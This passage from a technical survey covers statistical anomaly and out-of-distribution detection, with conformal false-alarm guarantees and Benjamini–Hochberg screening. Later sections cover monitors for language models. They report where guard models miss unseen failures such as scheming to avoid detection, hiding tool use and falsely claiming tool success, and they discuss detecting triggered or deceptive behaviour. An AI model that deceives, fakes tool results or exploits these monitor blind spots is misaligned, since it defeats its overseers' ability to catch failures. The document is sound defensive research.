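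Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that, above about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data, so successful models must always be extrapolating. In one experiment, they passed the CIFAR images, a standard set of small photographs, through an image classifier trained on other photographs and kept a random selection of its 512 features. With 10 features, 92 per cent of the test images fell inside the hull of 50,000 training images. With 20 features, 21 per cent did, and with 30, practically none did.

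On the same data, however, test images rarely fall outside the bounding box. With 30 features and 50,000 training images, the probability is at most 60/50,001, or 0.12 per cent, by the lemma. Nearly every test image outside the hull therefore has each of its 30 features within the range seen in training.

Balestriero and colleagues cited *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (Bárány and Füredi, 1988) for theoretical support, but they misstated its result. The paper shows when N points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball are all corners of their convex hull. For large d, this is almost certain if N is slightly below 2^(d/2) and almost impossible once N exceeds 2^(d/2) by a factor of a modest power of d. Balestriero and colleagues presented roughly this threshold as the number of training points beyond which a single new point almost surely falls inside the hull. But nearly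 all of the points may still be corners after some have stopped being corners, so a new point may still be likely to fall outside.

The true threshold for a single new point is far higher than 2^(d/2). Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, proved that with about (d/2)^(d/2) points in the ball, the probability that a new point falls inside their hull approaches 37 per cent as d grows. For d = 100, this is about 10⁸⁵ points, compared with 10¹⁵ for 2^(d/2). The mistake therefore understated the case for extrapolation, at least for a ball. For points spread evenly through a cube, the threshold is about 2.14^d, or 10³³ points for d = 100, which is still too many to collect.

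The more serious objections concern the choice of coordinates and the meaning of "extrapolation". Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, studied the last hidden layer of typical networks using an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and rebuilds it. The layer's activity varied along only a few underlying dimensions, and along fewer in better models. In this compressed space, most test points lay inside the hull of the training points. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification requires extrapolation even with 64 features, but describes its extent as "significant yet limited".

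Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection about coordinates. They took all the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others, and used eight common methods to plot them in two dimensions. In the plots, many of the corners appear to lie inside the hull. Reducing the number of dimensions can therefore create interpolation that was absent from the original space. But the original space may not be the right one to use either, since a network's answer may depend on only a few combinations of its features.

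Balestriero and colleagues conclude that lying outside the hull is a poor indicator of how well a model will perform. Bonnasse-Gahot, on the other side of the debate, also finds that hull membership does not seem to be the relevant criterion. When nearly every ordinary point lies outside the hull, lying outside does not show that an input is unusual, so it is a poor basis for an alarm.

### Monitors that watch the range of each neuron

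The box has been used more in practice than the hull. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, proposed a monitor that records the lowest and highest value of each neuron in one or more layers of a trained network. It keeps separate boxes for each class, and for clusters of similar inputs within a class. The monitor warns when a new input's activations fall outside every box for the predicted class. Henzinger and colleagues also tried balls, which were too coarse because neurons have different ranges.

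The number of coordinates d is now the number of neurons watched. The two networks in *Outside the Box* have 40 and 84 neurons in their last hidden layers. For one box built from 999 held-out inputs, the lemma limits the false alarm rate to 8 per cent for the first network and 16.8 per cent for the second. With several boxes, k can be as high as 2d times the number of boxes, even if the clusters are fixed in advance. Thirty boxes over 40 neurons would give a limit of 4 per cent with 60,000 inputs.

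Henzinger and colleagues call a monitor converged when no further input from a known class would enlarge its boxes, and they show that false alarms then stop. By the lemma, the next ordinary input enlarges a box with probability at most 2d/(N + 1), which limits how far the box can be from convergence. In their test on German traffic signs, the network had 84 neurons in its last hidden layer and each class had fewer than 1,000 training images. They found that the boxes had not converged enough, so they enlarged them by 10 per cent. Enlarging boxes by a percentage fixed beforehand can only reduce false alarms, so the bound still holds.

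However, the bound does not hold for boxes built from the network's own training images, as they usually are. An operator who needs the bound must build the boxes from held-out images. If the boxes are built only from images that the network classified correctly, as in *Outside the Box*, the bound covers only new images that the network classifies correctly.

A rule that warns whenever any neuron leaves its range becomes impractical in larger networks. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) monitors 17,664 neurons of an image classifier and sets their ranges from 100,000 reference images. If each range covered all the reference values, the lemma's upper bound on the probability of a false alarm would be 35 per cent. RangeAD instead counts how many neurons leave their ranges, and narrows each range by cutting off, for example, the lowest and highest 1 per cent of reference values.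 An ordinary image should then put about 350 neurons out of range on average, and an unusual image more.

Hinkamp and colleagues measured how often RangeAD gives a random strange image a higher count than a random ordinary one. It did so 97 per cent of the time for a mixture of astronomical photographs and optical illusions, compared with 68 per cent for the best of three other detectors. On the optical illusions alone, one of those detectors did slightly better than RangeAD. The network was trained on ImageNet, and the ordinary test images came from a subset of ImageNet, so its training data probably included some of them, which may have inflated the result. On 12 tabular data sets, RangeAD averaged at least 79 per cent, against 76 per cent for the best competitor. It took about 2 milliseconds per test set, because the network computes the activations anyway.

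*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) keeps the separate boxes and counts how many limits of the best-fitting box an image exceeds. It divides each class into a number of clusters close to the square root of the number of images in the class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so each class has about 22 clusters of roughly 23 images. With hundreds of features per image, the box bound is too loose to be useful for such small clusters, and a single exceeded limit is very weak evidence that an image is out of distribution.

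The count is still informative. By the same measure as before, images from very different collections got a higher count than CIFAR-100 images 88 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for a nearest-neighbour score. For images from more similar collections, the nearest-neighbour score did better, at 80 per cent compared with 77 per cent for the count. Adding earlier layers of the network helped with the very different images but not with the similar ones, which share with CIFAR-100 the colours, edges and textures that early layers respond to.

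These percentages measure how well the counts rank images but do not set a false-alarm rate. An operator can set one by comparing a new image's count with the counts of 999 further held-out images, regardless of how many neurons the monitor uses.

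## What such an alarm catches and what it misses

With 999 held-out reference points, an operator can set the false-alarm probability to 1 in 1,000 for any score, even a useless one. Suppose a monitor ignores its inputs and assigns each a random number between 0 and 1. By symmetry, an ordinary input scores above all 999 reference points with probability 1/1,000. A strange input does so with the same probability, so the alarm misses 999 in 1,000 strange inputs.

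The share of strange inputs that a better score catches depends on how high they score relative to ordinary inputs. As in the integral proof, an input that scores higher than a proportion u of ordinary inputs exceeds N independent reference points with probability uᴺ, so the detection rate is the average of uᴺ over the strange inputs. Suppose ordinary scores follow a bell curve and strange scores follow the same curve, shifted upwards. With N = 999, the alarm catches about 12 per cent of strange inputs if the shift is two standard deviations, and about 77 per cent if it is four. Recording more reference points lowers the detection rate because it raises the highest reference score. With 9,999 points and a shift of two standard deviations, the alarm catches only about 4 per cent. An operator cannot calculate these detection rates from the reference points, because they include no strange inputs.

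### Why there is no guarantee of detection

The more the strange source overlaps with the ordinary one, the less even the best alarm can achieve. Ngnie (2026), in *CP-POL + PPI*, uses the standard result that the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least 1 − δ. Here δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one set of inputs. The inputs that an alarm flags form such a set, so the share of strange inputs it catches can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most δ. If δ is 0.3 and the false-alarm rate is 0.001, no alarm can catch more than 30.1 per cent of strange inputs, even if its designer knows both sources perfectly.

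The distance can be zero even when the novelty matters a great deal. Suppose a classifier diagnoses chest X-rays, and a new disease appears whose X-rays look exactly like those of pneumonia. Ngnie compares two situations in which the inputs have the same distribution. In the first, every input has a label that occurred in training. In the second, some inputs have a new label that cannot be inferred from the input. A detector that receives only the inputs flags the same proportion in both. That proportion is its false-alarm rate in the first situation and its detection rate in the second, so the detector does no better than the random numbers.

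Most strange inputs differ from ordinary ones in some way, but that does not guarantee that an algorithm can learn to detect them. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough ordinary examples, gets close to the lowest achievable error for every pair of ordinary and strange sources under consideration. They prove that detection is not learnable when every pair is allowed, and that in some settings it is not learnable even when the two sources never produce the same input. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

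Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that ruling out overlap is not enough, even if the algorithm can decide how many examples to collect. For example, an operator might record several thousand different readings between 0 and 1. Ordinary readings may be spread evenly over the whole range, or they may come from a fixed list of a trillion values scattered over it, with novel readings falling in the gaps. The sample looks the same either way. A detector that accepts readings in the gaps misses every novel one if the list exists, while a detector that flags them flags nearly every ordinary reading if there is no list. Collecting more readings doesn't settle the question, because the list could be longer still.

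Detection becomes possible if the operator knows that every novel input lies more than some distance τ from every possible ordinary one. Garov and Chaudhuri propose accepting an input only if the training examples rule out its being novel. With a known gap, the alarm therefore accepts inputs within τ of a training point and flags all others. This nearest-neighbour alarm never misses a novel input, however few training points it has, and its false-alarm rate falls towards zero as their number grows. The rank-based alarm instead limits false alarms for any N but does not limit misses.

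The alarm can require an enormous number of training examples. Suppose ordinary inputs are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 10τ. The regions within τ of 999 training points cover less than a millionth of the cube, so the alarm would flag almost every ordinary input.

Other assumptions can replace the gap. A known limit on how abruptly the density of ordinary inputs can change is enough, since it rules out a list of isolated values. Another option is to assume that ordinary inputs have a density and fill a convex region that contains no novel inputs. The same procedure then accepts an input only if it lies in the convex hull of the training points. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that the false-alarm rate again falls towards zero, but that no fixed number of examples is enough for every such source. In high dimensions, where nearly every new ordinary point lies outside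 the hull, the rate could take a very large number of examples to fall.

All these conditions concern the sources, and ordinary data alone cannot confirm the ones that involve novel inputs. Ngnie considers a simpler condition, that every score above the threshold is at least 100 times as likely for a novel input as for an ordinary one. An alarm with a false-alarm rate of 0.001 then catches at least 10 per cent of novel inputs, but the operator would need examples of novel inputs, or a good theory of them, to know that this condition holds.

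### How many of the alarms are false

When novel inputs are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detection rate is good and the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is novel, the alarm catches half of the novel inputs, and its false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000. Out of a million inputs, 100 are novel and the alarm catches 50. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 ordinary inputs, so about 95 per cent of the alarms are false.

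The table shows how this share depends on how common novel inputs are, with the same false-alarm and detection rates.

| Novel inputs | Caught, per million inputs | False alarms, per million inputs | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 999 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 5,000 | 990 | 17% |
| 1 in 10 | 50,000 | 900 | 2% |

When novel inputs are rare, a better score hardly changes the share of alarms that are false. Even if the alarm caught all 100 novel inputs in the first row, 91 per cent of alarms would be false. For half the alarms to be genuine with 50 novel inputs caught, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1 in 20,000. If the threshold is still set at the highest reference score, that takes 19,999 reference points, and the resulting higher threshold would catch fewer novel inputs.

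The alarm is still informative. In the first row, it raises the probability that an input is novel from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 21. That may justify a quick check by a person, but probably not shutting down the system. An alarm from the random-number monitor would leave the probability at 1 in 10,000.

The frequency of alarms gives a lower bound on how common novel inputs are. If the false-alarm rate is f and a proportion m of all inputs sets off the alarm, at least (m − f)/(1 − f) of the inputs are novel, and exactly that proportion if the alarm catches every novel input. Ngnie uses an inequality of the same form. If 1 per cent of inputs set off an alarm with f = 0.001, at least 0.9 per cent are novel. The method fails when novel inputs are rare. In the first row, 1.05 inputs in 1,000 set off the alarm instead of 1, but the true false-alarm rate of a particular set of 999 reference points can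 easily be anywhere from 0.05 to 3 in 1,000.

### Novelty that is not extreme

Some strange inputs get low scores because they are too ordinary in the respect that the score measures. Suppose a source writes strings of 100 letters, choosing each letter independently. It picks "a" with probability 0.2 and each of 20 other letters with probability 0.04. The most probable string is "a" repeated 100 times. It is about 10⁵⁶ times as probable as any particular string with 20 a's, which is the average number. But the source practically never produces it, because vastly more strings have about 20 a's. Anyone who received it would suspect a stuck key, but an alarm for high surprisal would give it the lowest score of any string.

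If 144 features follow independent bell curves, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all points lie about 12 standard deviations from it. A blank image whose features all equal the average would have a Mahalanobis distance of 0, lower than that of every reference point.

This problem became prominent in work on generative models, which learn to produce new examples like their training data. Many also assign a likelihood to any input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes papers from 2018 and 2019 showing that such models can give foreign images a higher likelihood than images like those they were trained on. An alarm for low likelihood would then catch even fewer foreign images than the random numbers do.

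One reply is to test for typicality, which means checking whether an input's surprisal is close to the average for its source. In the example with letters, surprisal averages 290 in natural-logarithm units, with a standard deviation of about 6. The repeated letter has a surprisal of 161, which is 20 standard deviations below the average. An operator can detect this with a two-sided score, as CADES does for sequences of events. An alarm at both ends doubles the false-alarm probability, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 requires 1,999 reference points.

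A two-sided score still detects only changes that affect surprisal. Suppose a faulty program sorts the letters of every string alphabetically. The sorted strings look very different from the originals but have the same surprisal, because the source generates each letter independently. Counting how often neighbouring letters are in alphabetical order would reveal the fault, but the operator would have to think of that test first. Li and colleagues make the more general point that different definitions of typicality can lead to very different detectors, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

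They also object that density depends on the coordinates. The substitution u = F(x), which made the distribution disappear from the integral proof, spreads ordinary readings evenly between 0 and 1. They then all have the same density, so surprisal cannot rank one above another. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is novel are proportional to

p(x | novel) / p(x | ordinary),

which is the same in all coordinates. A model of the ordinary data provides only the denominator.

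An example from Li and colleagues shows how much the numerator can matter. Ordinary readings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and novel readings follow the same curve with mean 2. The usual measure of detection, AUROC, is the probability that a random novel input scores higher than a random ordinary one, so 50 per cent is chance. Surprisal under the correct model gives 86 per cent. Using the reading itself as the score gives 92 per cent, and surprisal can match this only under a badly wrong model whose mean is far below 0. But if the novel readings averaged −2 instead, the wrong model would give 8 per cent, while the correct one would still give 86. The correct model is therefore a reasonable choice when we don't know where novel readings will fall.

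The same conflict appeared in the features of an image classifier. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each class, then gradually replaced its covariance matrix with one that ignores how the features vary together. The fit worsened, but detection improved at every step.

### Scores taken from classifiers

Most detectors for images and text use a classifier trained for some other purpose. Some measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, and others measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known class to choose. Li and colleagues argue that neither quantity shows whether the input comes from a different source.

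A classifier may never learn the features that would distinguish novel inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network that recognised aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95 per cent accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely, because the network had not been trained to separate them. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7 per cent.

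An alarm based on uncertainty fails for other reasons. It can go off for an ordinary photograph that shows both a desk and a lamp, because the classifier may be unsure which label to give it. It can also miss a novel input, such as the giraffe that a detector labelled as a horse with confidence 0.96. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers, with the threshold set so that 5 per cent of ordinary images would set off the alarm. Scores based on uncertainty missed over 60 per cent of novel images on average. With a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, they missed over 95 per cent of the examples from a different collection, SNLI, whereas random scores would have missed 95 per cent. This failure is less serious than it looks, because SNLI poses the same task and the model may well have answered correctly.

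Larger networks, which learn more features, are one possible remedy. To estimate the best result that any feature-based detector could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features of both ordinary and novel images, which a real operator could not do. Even with a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier had an error of over 5 per cent on novel images chosen to resemble ImageNet, though a more flexible classifier might have reduced it. Practical detectors did considerably worse, largely because they also counted features that were irrelevant to the difference between ordinary and novel images. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space improved detection by Mahalanobis distance by over 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one collection of novel images made detection worse on others.

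Another remedy is to give the classifier an extra class for everything else. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as novel but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. The extra class therefore helps only if the designer can roughly predict what novel inputs will look like.

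Fang and colleagues are more optimistic about some of the same methods. Their theory supports several classifier-based detectors when novel images differ clearly from ordinary ones in both content and style. This is compatible with the paper by Li and colleagues, where the hardest cases are mostly novel inputs that resemble ordinary ones.

### How much detection varies in tests

The false-alarm guarantee has little to do with how well a score detects out-of-distribution inputs, as a test on standard benchmarks shows. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) evaluated 18 scores on image classifiers. They used the calibration-conditional correction of Bates and colleagues to allow for an unlucky set of ordinary test images. To be 99 per cent sure of not understating the false-alarm rate, they had to lower each AUROC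 by only about 1 or 2 points.

The differences between scores were much larger. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where the novel images were fairly similar to the ordinary ones, a nearest-neighbour score reached 90.7 per cent before the correction and a score called ASH reached 74.1. On a subset of ImageNet, where the novel images were very different, ASH was the best at 94.2 per cent, and a score called RankFeat reached 39.0, well below chance. An operator could have calibrated any of these scores to the same false-alarm rate. The correction accounts for chance in the selection of ordinary images but cannot account for novel images unlike those in the benchmark.

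Detection is just as uneven when the unusual event is a change in a language model's behavior. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice" names, and to use a faulty rule of thumb if it contained one of 16 "Bob" names. They then fitted detectors to the models' internal activity on easy "Alice" questions, and tested whether the detectors ranked "Bob" prompts as more unusual than "Alice" prompts on hard questions with unfamiliar names.

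The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 82 per cent for Mistral and 74 per cent for Llama. On addition, all the detectors together averaged 86 per cent for Mistral and 93 per cent for Llama, and the best detector for each model scored 100 per cent. On judging whether a text is positive or negative, the averages were 49 and 53 per cent, although both models had learned to behave differently for the two groups of names. Detectors based on the models' activity tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so combining several of them would probably not catch what each one misses. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks.

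Most tasks were easier in an earlier version of the test, which used only the names Alice and Bob. The detectors were probably responding to the name itself, which would not help an operator who does not know what will trigger the bad behaviour.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) presents MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark for monitors that read a language model's conversations and flag unsafe ones. Ready-made monitors have already been trained on most known kinds of failure, so it is hard to find one that would be new to them. The researchers therefore trained their own monitors, called guard models, on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, then tested the monitors on those seven kinds.

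They also combined the guard model with two measures of unusualness: the Mahalanobis distance of the model's internal activity, and perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the words of a conversation poorly. They set each threshold so that 1 per cent of ordinary safe conversations exceeded it. The table shows the share of each kind of failure that the monitors caught with Gemma 2 9B.

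| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With both measures added |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Pretending that a missing or failed tool worked | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure computer code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
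| Average of the seven kinds | 31.3% | 39.2% |

The guard model caught 90.8 per cent of unsafe conversations of the kinds it had learned from, so most of the new kinds were much harder. The added measures helped on average, without any examples of the new failures. In another set of tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with such measures did at least as well as a 32-billion-parameter one without them. But for false claims about tools and for insecure code, the combined monitor caught less than the 1 per cent that random flagging would catch.

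Feng and colleagues partly explain the failures with tools. Perplexity is an average over all the words in a conversation, and a false claim about a tool may involve only a few of them. Scoring each stretch of a conversation separately, as Laxhammar and Falkman did with ship routes, might help.

### Harmful and harmless novelty

Alarms for unusual inputs also flag many that are harmless. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili and gave them to the same monitors. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but adding the Mahalanobis distance raised the figure to 98.4 per cent. The 1 per cent limit on false alarms still held for conversations like the reference ones, but the Swahili conversations were unlike those. When the researchers added 20 Swahili conversations to the data for the distance measure, the share of Swahili conversations flagged fell to 7.6 per cent,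 and the monitor still caught as many failures on average. This remedy works only after someone has examined the new kind of input and decided it is harmless.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to identify harmful novelty more directly, by checking whether a model produces its output for an unusual reason. Paul Christiano proposed it in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting the knowledge stored in a model.

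In Christiano's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people check the diamond through cameras. In the training examples, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. Researchers would explain how the model's internal computation leads it to predict such pictures, then check whether the same explanation applies to each new plan. If the model predicts that the cameras will show the diamond because someone has tampered with them, the explanation no longer applies, and the detector flags the plan. Unlike a score for unusual inputs, this method could in principle accept a strange input that the model handles in the normal way.

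The method might also flag good plans. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in the training examples. If a robber then appears and the system stops the theft with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a new reason. Christiano acknowledges that the detector might flag this defence as readily as it flags tampering.

A possible solution is to use two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, that fact causes both sensors to give normal readings, whether or not someone had to defend it. A thief would have to tamper with each sensor separately. The detector could therefore trace the causes of the two readings back to where they meet, and flag a plan only if they do not meet at the diamond being safe.

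Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that anyone can draw the boundary between normal and abnormal in the right place. Suppose a robber attacks with a swarm of nanobots and the system defends the diamond with its own swarm, although nanobots never appeared in training. It is hard to see how a detector could class this defence as normal and tampering as abnormal. Others at ARC agreed that such cases would cause false alarms but expected them to be rare. Matolcsi suspected that even an unfamiliar type of drill might cause one. They could not settle the disagreement because ARC had no working algorithm to test.

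ARC's later version of the two-sensor idea relies on incomplete tampering leaving inconsistent evidence. If the detector removes half of the actions in a plan to deceive the cameras, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty vault. Removing half of an honest defence may lead to a theft, but the cameras should still agree. Matolcsi points to an exception that ARC also recognises. If the robber tries to tamper with the cameras and the system protects them, removing half of the system's actions leaves some cameras unprotected. The cameras then disagree, and the detector flags an honest defence.

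Christiano suggests that, when the concern is a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, it may be enough to flag every unusual case and examine it more closely, without the detector having to separate harmful from harmless novelty. But such a model might not set off the alarm. Matolcsi argues that a model that behaves well in training only to gain power later, and then betrays its operators, may be acting for the same reason throughout.

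## Screening many new inputs against one training set

An ordinary input exceeds all 999 reference scores with probability 1 in 1,000, but a monitor that checks 1,000 ordinary inputs has 1,000 chances to raise a false alarm. If N reference points and M new points are exchangeable and their scores cannot tie, each of the N + M points is equally likely to have the highest score. At least one new point exceeds all the reference points, and so raises a false alarm, exactly when a new point has the highest score. This happens with probability M/(N + M).

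With N = 999 training points, the probability of at least one false alarm is about one half for 1,000 new inputs and 90 per cent for 9,000. If each of the 1,000 inputs had its own fresh set of 999 training points, the comparisons would be independent and the probability would be 63 per cent. The expected number of false alarms among 1,000 inputs is one whether the training set is shared or not. Batches with a false alarm are therefore less common with a shared set, but they contain more false alarms on average.

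### Why false alarms come in clusters

Suppose the first new input is ordinary and exceeds all 999 reference scores, which has probability 1/1,000. The next ordinary input then also exceeds them all with probability 2/1,001, about twice as high. Both inputs exceed the reference scores only if they take the top two of 1,001 places, which has probability 2/(1,001 × 1,000), and dividing this by 1/1,000 gives 2/1,001. The first alarm is evidence that the highest reference score is unusually low, which makes further alarms more likely.

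*Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* describes the sequence of p-values with a Pólya urn. The urn starts with N + 1 balls of different colours, one for each possible p-value. Each draw gives the p-value of the next ordinary input, and the ball goes back with another of the same colour. If k of the first t ordinary inputs have set off the alarm by exceeding every reference score, k + 1 of the urn's N + 1 + t balls have the alarm colour, so the next one sets off the alarm with probability (k + 1)/(N + 1 + t). With N = 999, the probability after 1,000 ordinary inputs is 1 in 2,000 if there have been no alarms and 6 in 2,000 if there have been five.

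Among 1,000 ordinary inputs, the probability of at least k false alarms is roughly 1/2ᵏ for small k. The probability of five or more is about 3 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent if the comparisons were independent.

Bates and colleagues prove that the p-values of any two ordinary inputs have a correlation of 1/(N + 2), which is about 0.001 here. This small correlation matters because a large batch contains many pairs. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) calculates that, for M ordinary inputs, the correlation multiplies the variance of the number of false alarms by about 1 + M/N. For a million ordinary inputs, the expected number of false alarms is 1,000, and the standard deviation is also about 1,000, compared with 32 if the comparisons were independent. The extra variation arises because the false-alarm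 rate differs between reference sets, following a Beta(1, N) distribution.

### A threshold that rises with each record

An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold to each new highest score. The i-th new input then has to exceed N + i − 1 earlier scores, which an ordinary input does with probability 1/(N + i). Over M ordinary inputs, the expected number of false alarms is

1/(N + 1) + 1/(N + 2) + … + 1/(N + M) ≈ ln((N + M)/N).

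With N = 999 and a million inputs, this is about 6.9 false alarms, compared with 1,000 for the fixed threshold. *Extremes and Records* (2019) shows that the number of records grows logarithmically, so a billion inputs would produce only about 14 false alarms. The number is also much more predictable. *On multidimensional record patterns* (2019) shows that records at different times occur independently, so a million inputs produce between 2 and 13 false alarms about 98 per cent of the time. With the fixed threshold, the middle 90 per cent of training sets produce from about 50 to 3,000.

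Raising the threshold makes the alarm less sensitive. In the earlier example of two bell curves two standard deviations apart, the fixed threshold catches about 12 per cent of strange inputs. After a million ordinary inputs, the rising threshold catches about 0.25 per cent.

One strange input can also keep the alarm from flagging later ones. Suppose a camera breaks and its next 10,000 pictures all score above every ordinary picture. An alarm with a fixed threshold flags all 10,000, but one whose threshold rises to each new highest score flags only the pictures that set a new record, about 10 on average. An operator can avoid this by raising the threshold only after a person has confirmed that an alarm was false.

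A third option is to compare each input with all earlier ones and flag it if it ranks in the top thousandth. A million ordinary inputs then produce just under 1,000 false alarms, with a standard deviation of about 32. The alarms are independent because the rank of each new score doesn't depend on the order of the earlier ones. The growing reference set has to stay almost free of strange inputs, since each one added can raise the threshold.

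### Combining the evidence from a batch

Fisher's combination test checks whether a batch of M inputs contains any strange ones by combining evidence that may be weak for each input alone. It computes −2 times the sum of the natural logarithms of the M p-values. If every input is ordinary and the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, this total follows a chi-squared distribution with 2M degrees of freedom. A total above the 95th percentile of that distribution counts as evidence of strange inputs, so the test should give a false alarm for 5 per cent of ordinary batches.

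Sharing a reference set makes the test give false alarms much more often. Bates and colleagues show that, for large batches with γ test points per reference point, the resulting correlation multiplies the variance of the total by 1 + γ. With three test points per reference point, the standard deviation doubles, so a limit meant to be 1.645 standard deviations above the mean is only 0.82 above it. The test then reports strange inputs in 20.5 per cent of ordinary batches, instead of the intended 5 per cent. For the unluckiest tenth of reference sets, the rate is at least 71.7 per cent.

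Bates and colleagues also give a correction that restores the 5 per cent error rate on average over reference sets. It divides the total's distance from its expected value, 2M, by √(1 + γ) before comparing the result with the usual limit.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

An operator who has to investigate each alarm may care most about what share of the alarms are false. The false discovery proportion is this share in one batch, counted as 0 if there are no alarms. The false discovery rate is its expected value. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure that keeps this rate at or below a chosen level α:

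1. Sort the M p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th lowest p-value is at most αk/M.
3. Flag the k inputs with the lowest p-values. If no k qualifies, flag nothing.

For ten inputs and α = 0.1, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. Suppose the four lowest p-values are 0.004, 0.024, 0.028 and 0.045, and the rest are above 0.2. The third is the last p-value below its limit, so the procedure flags the three inputs with the lowest p-values, even though the second p-value is above its limit of 0.02.

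Araz and Spannowsky give a proof for independent p-values. For any ordinary input, let r be the number of inputs that the procedure would flag if this input's p-value were 0. If the procedure flags the input, it flags r inputs in total, so this false alarm adds 1/r to the false discovery proportion. The procedure flags the input only if its p-value is at most αr/M. Because r depends only on the other p-values, which are independent of this one, the probability of this is at most αr/M. The expected addition is therefore at most 1/r × αr/M = α/M. A batch has at most M ordinary inputs, so the false discovery rate is at most α.

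With a shared reference set, r is no longer independent of the input's p-value. But a reference set without high scores lowers all the p-values together, so a false alarm caused by such a set tends to come with other alarms and so is a smaller share of the total. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values have positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS), which means that a higher p-value for one ordinary input never makes it less likely that the p-values as a group are high. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli had proved in 2001 that the procedure works under this condition. For p-values with arbitrary dependence, the known correction divides α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M, or about 7.5 for 1,000 inputs.

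If every input in a batch is ordinary, any alarm makes the false discovery proportion 100 per cent. The procedure therefore raises an alarm in at most a proportion α of such batches. With 999 reference points, 1,000 ordinary inputs and α = 0.1, at most 10 per cent of batches raise an alarm, compared with about 50 per cent under a rule that flags every input that lies beyond all the reference points.

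The guarantee is still an average over reference sets. In *Beyond Validity*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) simulated batches of 1,000 inputs, 50 of them anomalies, with reference sets of 1,000 points. The false discovery rate exceeded its 10 per cent target for 31 per cent of the reference sets. Calibration-conditional p-values reduced this to at most 2 per cent of sets, but at 90 per cent confidence the share of anomalies found fell from 55.7 per cent to 0.1 per cent. In *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, Song, Jin and Candès (2026) instead bound the actual proportion of false alarms in a batch. Their bounds hold for every threshold at once with high probability, so an operator can look at the data before choosing a threshold.

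### The lowest possible p-value

No conformal p-value is below 1/(N + 1), so the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can flag k of M inputs only if

1/(N + 1) ≤ αk/M.

If one input in a batch of a million is novel and α = 0.1, flagging only that input requires a p-value of at most 1 in 10 million, which takes about 10 million reference points. The table gives the number of reference points needed to flag only the novel inputs in a batch of this size, if every novel input scores above every reference point.

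| Novel inputs in a million | Reference points needed at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999,999 |
| 100 | 99,999 |
| 10,000 | 999 |

The requirement depends on the proportion of novel inputs, not the size of the batch. With 999 reference points, at least 1 per cent of the batch must be novel.

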